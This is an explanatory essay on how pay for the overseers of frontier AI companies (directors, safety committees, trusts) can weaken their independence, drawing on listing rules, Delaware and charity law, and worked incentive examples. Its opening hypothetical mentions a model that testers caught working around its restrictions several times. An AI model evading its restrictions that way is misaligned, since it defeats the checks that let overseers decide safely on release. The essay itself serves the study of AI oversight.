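# Paying the independent overseers of frontier AI companies: how remuneration can protect or weaken their independence

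## Who oversees frontier AI companies, and how pay can bias them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models. Their overseers sit on boards, committees, trusts or panels, and their job is to check what management does. Most overseers receive pay for this work, and the money usually comes from the company they oversee, either directly or through a charity or trust. The terms of that pay can make it easier or harder for them to say no to management.

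This matters most when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a committee of four, all paid by the company, is reviewing a finished model. Customers are waiting, and a rival will probably launch within weeks. The safety test results are ambiguous: the model mostly behaves, but testers caught it working around its restrictions several times. Management wants to release it. The committee can agree, or it can hold the model back for two months while engineers work on the problem, which might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

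Oversight committees do sometimes delay models. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and adds that Kolter described no pushback. Managers sometimes hold a model back themselves. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. Overseers matter most when managers think a model is ready and the overseers disagree.

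### Four kinds of overseer

The most familiar overseers are company directors, who sit on the board that hires and can fire the chief executive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety and risk committee on its board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A board can in principle overrule management on anything, including a release. It is less clear whether Anthropic's management has to bring each release to the board. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for it.

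A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes OpenAI's directors, and Kolter's committee is part of the charity's board. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Few overseers have such direct power over a model. The Foundation appointed the committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, in September 2026.

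Trustees who elect directors oversee a company indirectly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees, elects four of the company's seven directors and chose both members of the safety and risk committee. The trustees also advise the company. They have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they influence any particular release through the directors they elect.

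Outside advisory panels are in the weakest position, since they usually exist only because the company chose to set them up. Meta's Oversight Board is unusually strong because its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company, but its broader policy recommendations do not, and it oversees content rather than the release of AI models. Most panels can only advise. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser weapons, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which was about the strongest step they could take.

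### Why safety oversight differs from ordinary oversight

Ordinary boards also have trouble with divided loyalties, and companies usually respond by tying directors to the stockholders. Anthropic listed these ties in 2023, when it explained why it had created its trust. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock so that they gain when stockholders gain. These arrangements address the fear that an inattentive board will let managers waste the owners' money, since directors who own shares have a reason to supervise managers closely.

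A safety overseer may have to cost the shareholders money to protect people who never bought a share or signed a contract, which can look perverse from the shareholders' point of view. Economists call a harm that falls on such people an externality. An example with invented numbers shows how it can set shareholders' interests against everyone else's. Suppose that releasing a model now, rather than in two months, earns the company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident doing $500 billion of damage, of which lawsuits would bring $100 billion back to the company. The shareholders' expected loss from the accident is $1 billion, so the early release is worth it for them. The expected loss to everyone is $5 billion, so the release does more harm than good. A director who thinks only as a shareholder can calculate all this correctly and will still vote for the early release.

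Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

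Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the public benefit corporation form lets directors put the public first in a given case, but does not make them answerable to the public or change what they personally stand to gain. Only stockholders can sue them. OpenAI's company charter is stricter on safety and security. On those matters, directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to the memorandum with the California Attorney General. A director who owns shares has a personal reason to consider those interests anyway.

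Anthropic says it sees no conflict between public benefit and commercial success in most day-to-day decisions, and it expects the trust to concern itself with extreme events. That is plausible, and a serious accident would hurt shareholders too. But the company also told prospective investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", in a filing quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). A safety overseer's pay has to suit the few decisions where the two interests conflict, even if it makes no difference to the others.

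### Conflicts of interest, actual bias and its appearance

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge on behalf of others also has a personal interest that could pull their judgment another way. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General likewise requires that an independent director of the company have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", as determined by the company's own board. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse them of anything, because a person in that situation may still decide well.

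Actual bias means that the interest changed the decision, as when an overseer would have voted for a delay but did not because of the money. Overseers may sincerely believe that they weighed only the evidence, so their own account is weak evidence of whether they were biased. The appearance of bias means that a reasonable outsider who knew about the interest would doubt the decision, whatever the actual reasons for it. Either kind of bias can occur without the other. An overseer with a large, public shareholding may still vote for a costly delay, while one with no visible ties may be lenient with management in the private hope of a job.

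OpenAI's first safety committee was hard to trust because it was meant to check management, yet the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on it. This was so even without proof that he had biased any particular recommendation. OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May of that year, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. By September, OpenAI had replaced it with a new committee that was chaired by Kolter, did not include Altman, and had the power to delay releases. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* (2024) interpreted the change as an attempt to answer concerns about conflicts of interest.

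Appearances matter more in this field because outsiders see little of the overseers' decisions. In an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The two formal delays came out later, in court testimony. The public therefore has to judge the overseers by what it can learn about them, and how they earn their money is one of the easier facts to check.

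### The forms pay takes

A retainer is a fixed yearly cash fee for serving as an overseer. It does not depend on the share price or on whether the company releases the model.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met, usually that the holder has stayed in the post for a certain time. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU is worth something as long as the share is, and its value rises and falls with the share price.

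A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. The holder of an option to buy at $100 gains $40 if the share rises to $140. If the share falls, the holder doesn't buy, and is no worse off at $60 than at $90. Options therefore reward a rise in the price without penalizing a deep fall more than a shallow one.

Equity pay, such as RSUs or options, vests when it becomes the holder's own. A director who receives 4,000 RSUs that vest in equal parts over four years, and who leaves after one year, normally keeps 1,000 and loses the rest. Equity pay that vests over time therefore gives directors a financial reason to stay on the board as well as to want a higher share price.

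Companies mix these forms of pay. Anthropic pays its directors partly in shares but gives its trustees no equity, and it cites this lack of equity as one reason the trustees are independent.

### Four channels by which money can sway an overseer

Money can reach an overseer's judgment through a stake in the company's value, through dependence on the fee, through fear of losing the post, and through outside ties or future rewards. A rough sum shows how they fit together. What an overseer stands to lose, in money, by voting for a delay is:

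*(value of shares held × expected fall in the price) + (yearly fee × years left × added chance of losing the seat) + losses through outside ties*

An overseer might hold $400,000 of company shares, earn a fee of $100,000 a year, and expect to serve three more years. If a delay would cut the share price by 5% and raise the chance of immediately losing the seat by 20 percentage points, voting for it would cost the overseer $20,000 in share value and an expected $60,000 in fees, not counting any outside ties. Hardly anyone would calculate this before a meeting, but the incentive exists anyway. Different parts of a pay policy affect different parts of this cost.

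An overseer's stake in the company's value depends on the form of pay. Paying cash instead of shares reduces the $20,000 to zero only if the overseer holds no shares from elsewhere, so a policy of paying cash also needs a rule on private holdings. The prospect of profit can also influence overseers when no particular vote is at stake. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the OpenAI charity's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

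How much overseers depend on a fee is determined by its size relative to their other income and wealth. Losing $80,000 a year would matter little to someone who earns $3 million, but an academic for whom it is half of all income could have to sell their house. Two members of the same committee on identical terms can therefore be under very different pressure, and a policy based only on the amount won't account for this. However, a low fee tends to leave the work to people who are already rich or who can spare only a few hours for it.

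An overseer's fear of losing the post depends mainly on who has the power to appoint, reappoint and remove, and to a lesser degree on who sets the fee and could cut it. In the example above, a fixed term with the fee guaranteed to the end would remove most of the $60,000. Unvested shares increase the fear, because a director who loses the seat normally loses them too. The fear has some basis. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts. A later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, and nothing suggests that those directors were thinking about their fees. Still, anyone who has since joined such a board knows that most of them lost their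 seats after the vote.

Setting an overseer's fee does little to limit the influence of outside ties and future rewards. An overseer may hold shares in a supplier or a rival, or run a business that depends on the company's goodwill. Two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and Not For Private Gain argues that this may create conflicts of interest. Careers raise a similar difficulty, because few people know the subject well and they move among the same few institutions. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, then worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now helps to oversee OpenAI. A safety committee needs that sort of experience, but it also means that an overseer's next employer may be the company under review or one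 of its competitors. The rules that accompany pay can address these conflicts. They include disclosure of interests, recusal (stepping out of a decision in which the overseer has a personal interest), divestiture (selling or giving up the conflicting holding), and waiting periods before an overseer may take a job with the company.

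## What law and listing rules say about overseers' pay

Lawmakers and stock exchanges wrote most of the rules on overseers' pay before frontier AI companies existed, to prevent false accounts, excessive executive pay and charities that enrich their insiders. Which rules apply depends on how a company is organized. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it must follow the rules of the exchange and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so the listing rules don't apply to it, but the charity that appoints its directors must obey charity law. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors may pay themselves.

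### The exchanges' test of independence

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*, a director counts as independent only if the board decides that they have no material relationship with the company. Because the board is judging one of its own members, the exchange also sets fixed limits that the board cannot waive. For instance, a director is not independent if the company employed them within the last three years.

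The most important pay limit is $120,000. A director is not independent if they or a close family member received more than that from the company in any twelve-month period within the last three years. Board and committee fees and pensions for earlier work don't count toward the limit.

The NYSE's 2026 text still has the $120,000 figure. Nasdaq raised its own limit from $100,000 to $120,000 in 2008, and the SEC (2008) reported no comments on the proposal. The new figure matched a threshold in the SEC's disclosure rules, according to Cahill's *Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange Modify Rules for Director Independence* (2008). It seems to have been chosen more for consistency with those rules than from any estimate of how much money would sway a director. Inflation has since cut the limit's real value by about a third, which has made the test stricter, although nobody decided to tighten it.

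The exemption for board fees has odd results. A director who earns a $90,000 retainer plus $130,000 for advising the company's engineers fails the test, while one who earns $500,000 for board service alone, mostly in shares, passes. This makes some sense, because directors have to be paid, whereas a consulting contract is a favor that managers can renew or withdraw. But a director who relies on a $500,000 board fee also has a lot to lose.

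The NYSE also does not regard owning "even a significant amount of stock, by itself" as a bar to independence, because its stated concern is "independence from management". Nasdaq takes the same position. This approach suits the usual concern about managers wasting money better than it suits safety oversight, since a director can be fully independent of the chief executive and still stand to lose millions if a release is delayed.

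The rules on business ties are loose when the customer or supplier is large. Under the NYSE test, a director who works for a customer or supplier fails only if yearly payments between the two companies exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of the customer's or supplier's revenue. An executive of a customer with $50 billion in revenue could therefore pass even if that customer spent $900 million a year on the AI company's products, unless the AI company's board found the relationship material.

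The rules are even looser for donations, which matters because many AI experts work at universities and nonprofits. The NYSE does not count gifts to tax-exempt organizations as business payments. The company must disclose large gifts, but only if an independent director is an executive officer of the organization that received them. If a director is a professor whose laboratory depends on the company's grants, the company would not normally have to disclose them, though the board could still decide that the grants were a material tie.

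### Stricter rules for two committees

The audit committee oversees a company's accounts and its outside auditor, and its members face a much stricter independence test. Congress required this test in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC's rule, published in the eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, forbids members to accept "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries. They may still take pay for serving on the board and its committees.

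The $120,000 allowance does not apply here, as the SEC expressly declined to make an exception for small amounts, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. The rule also covers indirect payments to the member's spouse or minor child, or to a firm where the member is a partner or executive if that firm sells the company accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services.

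The same rule excludes anyone who controls the company, but it allows large shareholdings. A member who is not an executive officer and holds no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is not treated as a controller. Above 10%, whether a member counts as a controller depends on the facts. KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic before it listed. At an ordinary company of that size, an audit committee member could hold 1% of the shares, worth $15 billion, and stay on the committee, but would be disqualified by a $5,000 consulting fee.

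The compensation committee sets executives' pay. For each director on it, the NYSE requires the board to consider where the director's income comes from, including any consulting fees from the company, and whether the director is affiliated with the company. The board does this to judge whether these ties would impair the director's decisions about executive pay.

Nasdaq at first banned side fees for compensation committee members too, then switched to a similar weighing of factors. Cooley's *Nasdaq amends rules related to compensation committee composition* explains that the ban may have been a particular obstacle for smaller companies that had trouble recruiting directors. Cooley also points out that the newer rule is stricter in one respect, because it has no exception for board and committee fees. A Nasdaq board must consider whether any fee, even one below $120,000, would impair the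 director's judgment. This is the closest US exchange rules come to accepting that a board fee can itself be a problem, but the board members who make the decision usually receive much the same fee.

### No pay test for safety committees

Neither exchange requires a safety committee or sets a pay test for members of one that a company chooses to create. The table shows how the same payment or holding affects eligibility for each role.

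| Payment or holding | Independent director | Audit committee | Compensation committee | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board fee, in cash or shares | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but Nasdaq boards must weigh it | No specific rule |
| $50,000 a year for consulting | Allowed unless the board finds it material | Barred | Board must weigh it | No specific rule |
| $150,000 a year for consulting | Barred | Barred | Barred | No specific rule |
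| Large shareholding | Allowed | Safe up to 10% of a voting class | Board must weigh any affiliation | No specific rule |

A listed AI company could therefore remove a director from its audit committee over a $50,000 contract and put the same person in charge of reviewing its models. It could even appoint its chief executive to the safety committee. OpenAI, which is not listed, did this with Sam Altman in 2024.

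Controlled companies, in which a single person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for electing directors, are also exempt from some of the ordinary listing rules. Under the NYSE's manual, they need neither a majority of independent directors nor independent nominating and compensation committees. They must disclose that they are using the exemption, and the audit committee rules still apply. The usual justification is that a majority owner can protect its own interests. Nasdaq has a similar exemption, and Anthropic qualifies for it because its trust elects most of the board. KSL reported that the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

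Newly listed companies also get time to comply. The SEC's rule lets all but one member of the audit committee fail the independence test for the first 90 days after the offering is registered, and a minority of members fail it for the first year. The NYSE gives companies a year to form a board with an independent majority.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither fills the gap in rules on overseers' pay. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices, but it sets no pay or independence test for the directors involved.

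*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement does not cover how a company pays its own safety committee, but it raises a familiar problem, since an auditor may go easy on a client it hopes to keep. In financial auditing, the SEC's rule addresses this by making the audit committee, rather than management, directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. A safety committee could do the same for safety audits, although its own members' independence would then matter even more.

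### The UK's limits on options and performance pay

The UK's governance code focuses more on the form of a director's fee. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the code for companies listed in the UK's main categories, wherever they are incorporated. Under the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), companies either comply with each provision or explain in the annual report why they have not, and investors judge the explanation. The code is therefore not binding in the way that a US listing rule is.

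Provision 34 of the Code covers the pay of non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company. Under this provision, their pay "should not include share options or other performance-related elements" (quoted in the Institute of Directors' *Non-Executive Director Remuneration in the UK*, 2026). Elsewhere, the Code lists taking part in a share option or performance-related pay scheme among the circumstances likely to impair a director's independence. The same list includes payments from the company beyond the director's fee, with no $120,000 allowance.

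The guidance that accompanies the Code treats ordinary shares differently. The FRC revised it in November 2025, at the government's request according to Mondaq. The new wording, quoted in Board Agenda's *FRC issues guidance on share payments for non executive directors* (2025), lets boards pay non-executives "a portion of their fees in shares" and encourages companies to explain their reasons and any restrictions on selling the shares. The FRC (2025) stressed that the Code itself had not changed and that performance-related pay remained inappropriate for independent non-executives.

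The revision also allows some rights to acquire shares. Nigel Watson's *NED equity without strings. Why now?* describes these as acceptable if they have no link to performance and no "meaningful" exercise price, which is the price the director pays for the share. The price matters because a right to buy a £10 share for a penny is worth almost as much as the share itself, and loses value when the share does. A right to buy the share for £10 is an ordinary stock option, which lets the director profit if the share rises above £10 without having to bear the loss on the share if it falls.

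The IoD argues that boards should use their discretion over options despite Provision 34, as long as they justify the choice and attach no performance targets. It acknowledges that many investors disagree, and that the International Corporate Governance Network, which represents investors, generally discourages options for non-executives.

The UK approach is better than the American one for a safety overseer because it addresses how the way a company pays for board service can compromise a director. But it endorses shares because they align directors with shareholders. A director with a large block of ordinary shares could comply with Provision 34 and still lose a lot of money from a decision to delay a model.

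### Delaware and directors who set their own pay

Delaware law lets a board set its own members' pay unless the company's founding documents restrict it. If a shareholder challenges the pay in court, the directors ordinarily have to prove that both the amount and the way they decided it were entirely fair to the company, because they were on both sides of the transaction. They can avoid this burden if informed shareholders have approved the pay.

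The Delaware Supreme Court limited that protection in *In re Investors Bancorp* (2017). Shareholders of a bank holding company had approved a plan that set general limits on share awards and left the board to decide who got what. The board then gave its ten non-employee directors awards averaging more than $2 million each. The court held that shareholder approval protects directors when shareholders have approved the specific awards, or a formula that leaves the directors no discretion. If the directors choose the amounts themselves, a shareholder with a well-founded claim that they abused their discretion can make them prove the awards were fair. Tesla's directors settled a similar challenge to their pay.

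A cautious board can therefore ask shareholders to approve a fixed fee, or a formula such as "$200,000 of shares each year". Shareholder approval is a good check on directors overpaying themselves, but it does little to prevent pay that biases them towards shareholders, because shareholders are unlikely to object to directors who focus too much on the share price.

Delaware's March 2025 amendments to its corporation law give the exchange tests more weight. When a shareholder sues over a listed company's deal in which an executive has a personal interest, the court must now presume that another director is disinterested if the board has found that this director meets the exchange's independence standards. The shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Nomination by an interested person is not, on its own, evidence against a director. The presumption does not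 extend to transactions to which the director is a party, so it does not protect directors who vote to raise their own pay.

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations bear more directly on Anthropic and OpenAI. Since 2020, owning the company's stock has not by itself given a director a conflict of interest when balancing shareholders' returns against the public purpose, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. The legislature added this provision because most companies pay directors partly in stock, and without it almost any balancing decision might have been open to challenge. So a director with $10 million in shares can vote on whether safety justifies a costly delay without the shareholding alone counting as a conflict under Delaware law.

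### What charities may pay their directors

A US charity has no shareholders, so it cannot pay its directors in its own shares. Most charities pay their board members nothing, but federal tax law permits reasonable pay for real services. For most charities other than private foundations, the main sanction for excessive pay is a tax on the person who received it. If a charity pays a director $200,000 for work worth $120,000, the director owes a 25% tax on the $80,000 excess, or $20,000, and has to return the excess with interest. A director who fails to correct the overpayment in time owes a further 200%, or $160,000. Those who knowingly approved the overpayment may also owe a smaller tax.

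A charity can gain a presumption that the pay is reasonable if people with no conflict of interest approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons at the time. The first condition is hard to meet for a board that sets one fee for all its members, since everyone voting has an interest in the result. The comparisons may include for-profit businesses if the work is similar, so a charity that oversees a frontier AI company might reasonably look at what technology companies pay their directors. That could lead it to treat a large sum as reasonable.

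State law can add limits on who sits on the board. In charities incorporated in California as public benefit corporations, no more than 49% of directors may be people the charity has recently paid for services, or their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director doesn't count towards that limit, so a charity could pay every director and still comply. The stock exchanges make the same exemption.

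The law on charity pay mainly prevents insiders from taking money meant for a public purpose. It does less to address the risk that directors of a charity whose main asset is a stake in an AI company will be too lenient with that company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware addressed part of this problem at OpenAI through separate conditions.

### A proposal for mandatory safety committees

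In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee, modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of public companies. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, create a structure for holding management to that framework, and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that startups would rather spend the money on building models, but they consider the safety concerns serious enough to justify the cost.

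Their outline requires independence but does not specify how much a member may earn, in what form, or what shares a member may hold. Listed companies could fall back on the stock exchanges' independence tests, including the exemptions. Most startups are not listed, so a statute would need its own definition of independence. Legislators could copy the ban on side fees for audit committee members, which would rule out consulting contracts but still let a startup pay its safety committee entirely in stock. Many probably would, since startups are short of cash and often pay in stock already.

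Recruiting members from AI labs would make independence harder to define. Fan and Nguyen suggest drawing members from universities, AI labs and the private sector, with a public list of willing candidates that the venture capital industry's trade association might host. Researchers from AI labs are among the people best able to understand a model's test results, but many own shares in their current or former employers. A strict ban on such shares would exclude some of the best candidates or force them to sell. A rule limited to payments from the startup would not cover a member's shares in its closest rival.

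## Cash or shares: how the form of pay changes incentives

A startup that paid its safety committee mostly in stock would be following the example of the largest listed AI developers. Alphabet, which owns Google, pays each outside director $75,000 a year in cash and $350,000 in stock units, its version of RSUs, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends shareholders before the annual meeting. Meta's standard rate is $50,000 in cash and $375,000 in RSUs, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Both packages total $425,000, and more than four-fifths of each is stock.

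Microsoft's split between cash and stock is more even. Fintool's *John Stanton*, a summary of one director's disclosed pay, lists $140,000 in cash, including fees for committee work, and $242,500 in stock for fiscal 2025. Microsoft (2026) announced that Carmine Di Sibio, who joined the board in May 2026, would be paid on the same terms as the other directors. The amounts may have changed, because the company has issued a newer proxy statement for its meeting on December 8, 2026.

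| Company | Cash per year | Stock per year | Stock as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75,000 | $350,000 | 82% |
| Meta | $50,000 | $375,000 | 88% |
| Microsoft (one director, fiscal 2025) | $140,000 | $242,500 | 63% |

Some directors earn much more. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, received an extra $25,000 in cash and $150,000 in stock. Meta gives each new director a further $1 million in RSUs that vest over about four years, so its new directors earned between $1.5 million and $1.75 million in 2025.

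At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, the pay of the executives on the board depends even more on the share price. Business Reporter puts the 2025 pay of Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, at $85.8 million, largely in stock awards and retention grants. Musk, who is both chief executive and chairman, has a salary of $54,080 and an award of one billion restricted shares. Fortune (2026) reports that those shares vest in full only if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and a million people live on Mars. SpaceX's outside directors have to keep managers with these incentives in check.

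### The case for paying directors in shares

Alphabet says it pays directors partly in stock to align their interests with those of shareholders. A director on a flat fee of $100,000 gets the same amount whether or not the company wastes $10 billion on a bad acquisition. Questioning a chief executive's favorite project takes hours of preparation and makes for an unpleasant meeting, so a director with no money at stake may not challenge it. A director who owns $2 million of shares loses $20,000 if the project lowers the share price by 1%, and so has a financial reason to prepare.

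Paying directors in stock also saves cash, so a startup can recruit directors it couldn't otherwise afford. This argument is much weaker for very large companies such as Meta, which made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 and granted its outside directors a total of about $5 million in stock a year.

Supporters of equity pay also argue that it rewards patience. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so in principle a director who holds shares gains nothing from a decision that lifts this quarter's earnings but damages the next decade's. Alphabet strengthens the effect by vesting its stock units monthly over four years, and requires each outside director to build a shareholding of at least $1 million within five years of joining.

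A version of this argument applies to safety oversight too. A bad accident could bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and shareholders would pay for these. Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy group, made a similar point about child safety when it asked Meta's investors to support a study of safety-linked pay. Its *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) describes a pending case that could cost Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion. That is a fifth of a year's profit, and a director who holds shares has a financial reason to avoid losing it.

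So shares can push directors toward safety where the law makes the company pay for the harm it does, but the law often makes it pay very little. Proxy Impact also cites Australia's maximum fine for breaking its ban on social media for under-16s, about $32 million, which Meta earns in less than five hours.

### What a vote for delay costs a shareholder

Suppose an overseer holds $2 million of the company's shares and expects a delay to cut the price by 15%. Voting for the delay then has a private cost of:

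*$2,000,000 × 15% = $300,000*

If the retainer is $100,000 a year, one vote costs the overseer three years of fees. The holding in this example is not unusually large. A director who kept all the stock that Alphabet or Meta pays at the standard rate would have $2 million of it in less than six years, even if the price never rose. Even with Alphabet's required minimum holding of $1 million, a 15% fall would cost a director $150,000, twice the company's cash retainer.

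The 15% fall is more open to question. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so holding back one AI model for two months would probably lower its share price much less. A 1% fall would cost this overseer only $20,000. A double-digit fall is more plausible at a company that sells little besides its latest models and has a rival about to launch a better one. The same shareholding is therefore a greater threat to independence at a company that only does AI. The loss also depends on whether the price recovers. If two-thirds of the fall is reversed once the model ships, an overseer who didn't sell before then loses $100,000 rather than $300,000.

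A shareholder also gains from avoiding an accident, which offsets some of this cost. Suppose the committee has seen test results that investors haven't, implying a 1% chance of an accident bad enough to make the shares worthless. A delay that removed this danger would save the overseer an expected $20,000 (1% of $2 million), so voting for it would still have a net cost of $280,000. The overseer would break even only if the chance of ruin were 15%, and a safety committee should act before the risk is that high.

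For some directors, the form of their board pay hardly matters. John Doerr, a venture capitalist on Alphabet's board, is a trustee of a trust that holds 22.3 million of the company's shares. Hennessy sold some shares in March 2026 at about $303 each, according to a securities filing reposted by PortfolioSavvy (2026). At that price, the trust's holding is worth about $6.8 billion, and a 15% fall would reduce it by about $1 billion. Paying Doerr's yearly $437,000 entirely in cash would barely change his incentive to keep the share price high.

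### Options reward risk even when shareholders gain nothing

Stock options are worse than shares for a safety overseer. Consider a director with 10,000 options to buy shares at $100 each, when the share price is also $100 and the options expire soon after the committee's decision. If the committee delays the model and the price stays where it is, the options are worth nothing. If it approves a risky release, the price will go to either $160 or $40, with equal chance. At $160 each option is worth $60, and at $40 the director simply doesn't use it. On average the release is therefore worth:

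*10,000 × $60 × ½ = $300,000*

Yet the expected share price is $100 either way, so shareholders gain nothing on average from the risk. The last row of the table shows a worse gamble, in which failure cuts the price to $10.

| Outcome | Expected share price | Average value of 10,000 shares | Average value of 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at $100 | $100 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $160 or $40, equal chance | $100 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
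| $160 or $10, equal chance | $85 | $850,000 | $300,000 |

A director with ordinary shares would reject the worse gamble because it loses $150,000 on average, but a director with options would be equally happy with either. Options with years left to run have a less extreme effect on incentives, because they have value even when the share price is $100. But they still gain value when the company's future becomes more uncertain, and a safety committee often has to decide whether to accept more uncertainty.

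Alphabet and Meta pay their outside directors in stock units, which avoids this problem. But in March 2026 Meta offered options to its top executives for the first time since it listed in 2012 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO*, 2026). The first batch unlocks only if the share price reaches $1,116.08, which is 69% above its level at the end of 2025. These executives are responsible for the company's biggest strategic bets, and an executive who gets nothing from a modest rise has a reason to prefer a gamble. It would be a mistake to give the people overseeing them the same incentive.

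### A shareholder's loss stops at zero

Even ordinary shares give a director no reason to care about the full size of a disaster. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes an accident that does $3 trillion of damage. Even if the courts hold it responsible for every dollar, the victims can collect only about $1 trillion, which is all it has. An overseer with $2 million of shares loses $2 million, the same as if the accident had done $1 trillion or $50 trillion of damage. Other people bear all the damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. Shares are therefore least useful as an incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which are the main reason for having a safety committee.

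This also makes a share somewhat like an option when a company takes a risk that could destroy it. Shareholders get all the profit if the company succeeds but bear only part of the damage if it fails.

Directors have children and reputations, and they would dread a catastrophe whatever it did to their shares. This probably does more to keep them careful than any pay policy could. But directors paid in cash have the same reasons to be careful, so this isn't an argument for paying them in shares.

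### Fixed cash

Paying only in cash removes the $300,000 for an overseer with no other shares, but the company must then decide how much cash to pay. If Meta dropped its RSUs and kept the $50,000 retainer, a director's standard pay would fall by 88%, and some good candidates would turn the job down. If it replaced the RSUs with cash of equal value, a director who lost the seat would lose $425,000 a year. For an academic, fear of losing that much could weaken independence more than a modest shareholding would.

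Directors paid in cash also have no financial reason to catch waste. This is a drawback for a board that supervises acquisitions and budgets, but it matters much less for a committee that only reviews safety.

A company could instead invest part of the fee in a fund that holds shares in a wide range of other businesses. One delayed model would hardly affect the fund's value, but an accident that damaged the wider economy would lower it, so the overseer would bear a little of the harm to outsiders. Meta already has part of this arrangement in place, since its directors can defer their cash fees into investment funds. The fund would need to exclude the big AI companies and their suppliers, which make up a large part of the US stock market.

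### Shares held until after leaving the board

A company that insists on paying in shares can forbid directors to sell them until some years after they leave the board. A director who can sell next month gains if bad news stays hidden until then, while one who must wait until three years after leaving will probably still own the shares when the news comes out. A long wait also makes a temporary fall in the price matter less, which helps when a short delay would cause one.

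Meta offers a similar, voluntary arrangement. Its directors may defer their shares until they leave or until a date they choose. Two of them, John Arnold and Robert Kimmitt, deferred both their cash fees and their RSUs for 2025.

If directors can't sell the shares they are paid in, each year's grant gives them more to lose from a fall in the price. Eight years of stock at Alphabet's standard rate comes to $2.8 million before any rise in the price, and a 15% fall would then cost the director $420,000. If the shares become sellable on the day a director leaves, one who sees trouble coming has a reason to resign quietly and sell, even though the public would be better served by a director who stayed and challenged the company.

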